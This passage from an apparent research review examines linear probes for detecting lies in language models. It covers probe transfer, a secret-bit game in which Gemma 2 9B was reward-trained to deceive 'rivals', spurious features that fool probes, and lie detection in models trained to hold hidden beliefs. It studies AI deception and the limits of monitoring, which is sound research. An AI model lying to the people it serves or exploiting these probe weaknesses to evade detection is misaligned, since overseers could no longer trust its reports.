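Probes trained on other data detected both kinds of lying with an AUC of only about 0.55. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary types of truth. It would score below 0.5 if it had partly learned literal truth, because its training labels were the reverse of literal truth. But the reversed labels don't explain the 0.55. If the ordinary probes had still tracked literal truth under the "dishonest person" prompt, they would have scored near 0 on the inverted labels. Their score near 0.5 shows that they tracked neither literal truth nor the labels, so the prompt must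 also have changed the representation.

A single probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions exist alongside specific ones, and that a direction can work on two kinds of data even when probes transfer poorly between them. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same with images, where one readout fitted to all the domains worked in each. In both cases, the training data included labelled examples from every domain in the test, so the result doesn't show that the probe would detect a new kind of lie. The joint probe also can't be tracking literal truth, because the inverted labels contradict literal truth. It may track honesty in a broader sense, or combine several specific cues.

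An experiment on a smaller Llama model gives some support to the second possibility. Shifting the model's representation along most of the specific directions slightly favoured right answers over wrong ones, but shifting it along the general direction slightly favoured wrong ones.

The researchers could also predict how well a probe would transfer. For probes with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, trained on domains A and B, they calculated

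$$\frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_A}\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the representations in domain B vary. This accounted for 98% of the variation in AUC when they tested probe A on domain B. The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on domain B, and probe B is nearly always right there, so the close relationship is not surprising. It also requires a probe trained on labelled data from the new domain, so nobody could use it to check a probe before such labels exist.

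### When two targets have the same labels

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a simple game in which the two possible targets of a probe are known exactly. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival.

| Speaker | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
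| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

For allies, the bit and the required answer are always the same. A researcher who trains a "truth probe" on ally trials and one who trains an "answer probe" on them use identical data and get the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. For rivals, the labels are opposites, so the probe's two AUCs must add up to 1:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{answer}}=1-\text{AUC}_{\text{truth}} .$$

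The main experiment used Gemma 2 9B, trained with rewards until it gave a false answer in every rival trial. The model replied with one of two letters whose meanings changed each time, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting the letter. At the last layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an average AUC of 0.006 for the true bit in rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same representations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

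The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not be the only reason it did better. Still, the result shows that a linear probe could read the true bit. Probes can also work despite aliasing. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, probes trained on ally trials still read the true bit with AUCs of 0.82 and 0.97.

Training a fresh probe for each condition does not remove the ambiguity. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B various instructions to deceive rivals and, for one instruction, compared two probes. The fresh probe was trained on ally trials under that instruction, and the older probe had been trained under another instruction. Both were 100% accurate on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials the fresh probe had an AUC of 0.080 and the older one 0.986. Haller and colleagues avoided this problem by training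 their fresh probes on labelled examples of the altered text itself.

The game is an easy test of recovering the truth because the prompt states the bit, so the probe may only be detecting a copy of it. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both speakers was at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. But in that version, the model deceived rivals in only about half of the trials in one run, and no reward-trained model learned the task.

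### A spurious feature in the measuring instrument

These failures have the same structure as the cow and camel example, except that the classifier at fault is the probe.

| Classifier | Training data | Intended target | What else predicts the label | Cases that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | Cows on grass, camels on sand | Animal | Background | Cows on sand, camels on grass |
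| Truth probe | Affirmative statements | Truth | City and country match | Negated statements |
| Truth probe | Ally trials | Secret bit | Required answer | Rival trials |

As with the photos, testing on a random split of the training data cannot reveal the problem. An image network that relies on the background gives wrong answers. Relying on the wrong feature is worse in one respect for a probe, because researchers may mistake the probe's error for a failure in the representations of the network it is meant to measure.

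Adding the separating cases corrects only the confusions someone has thought of. In one test, Jayabahu applied a probe trained on both allies and rivals in the original game, without retraining it, to the version where the model had to work out the bit. Its AUC fell as low as 0.282, while newly trained probes reached 1.000.

Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a probe could track instead of truth, such as "true and commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community". Researchers can use popular misconceptions to distinguish truth from common belief, because experts know the right answers. Scientific acceptance is harder to distinguish from truth, because when the scientific community is wrong about something, nobody has the correct label. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple statements cannot distinguish truth from common belief.

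Using larger models has not solved the problem for lie detection. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion weights. When a prompt told the model to lie, probes detected the lies better in more capable models, but they did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. A detector that used those models' written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs. The probes had been trained on other data, so their poor results are only weak evidence that the beliefs were missing from the models' representations.
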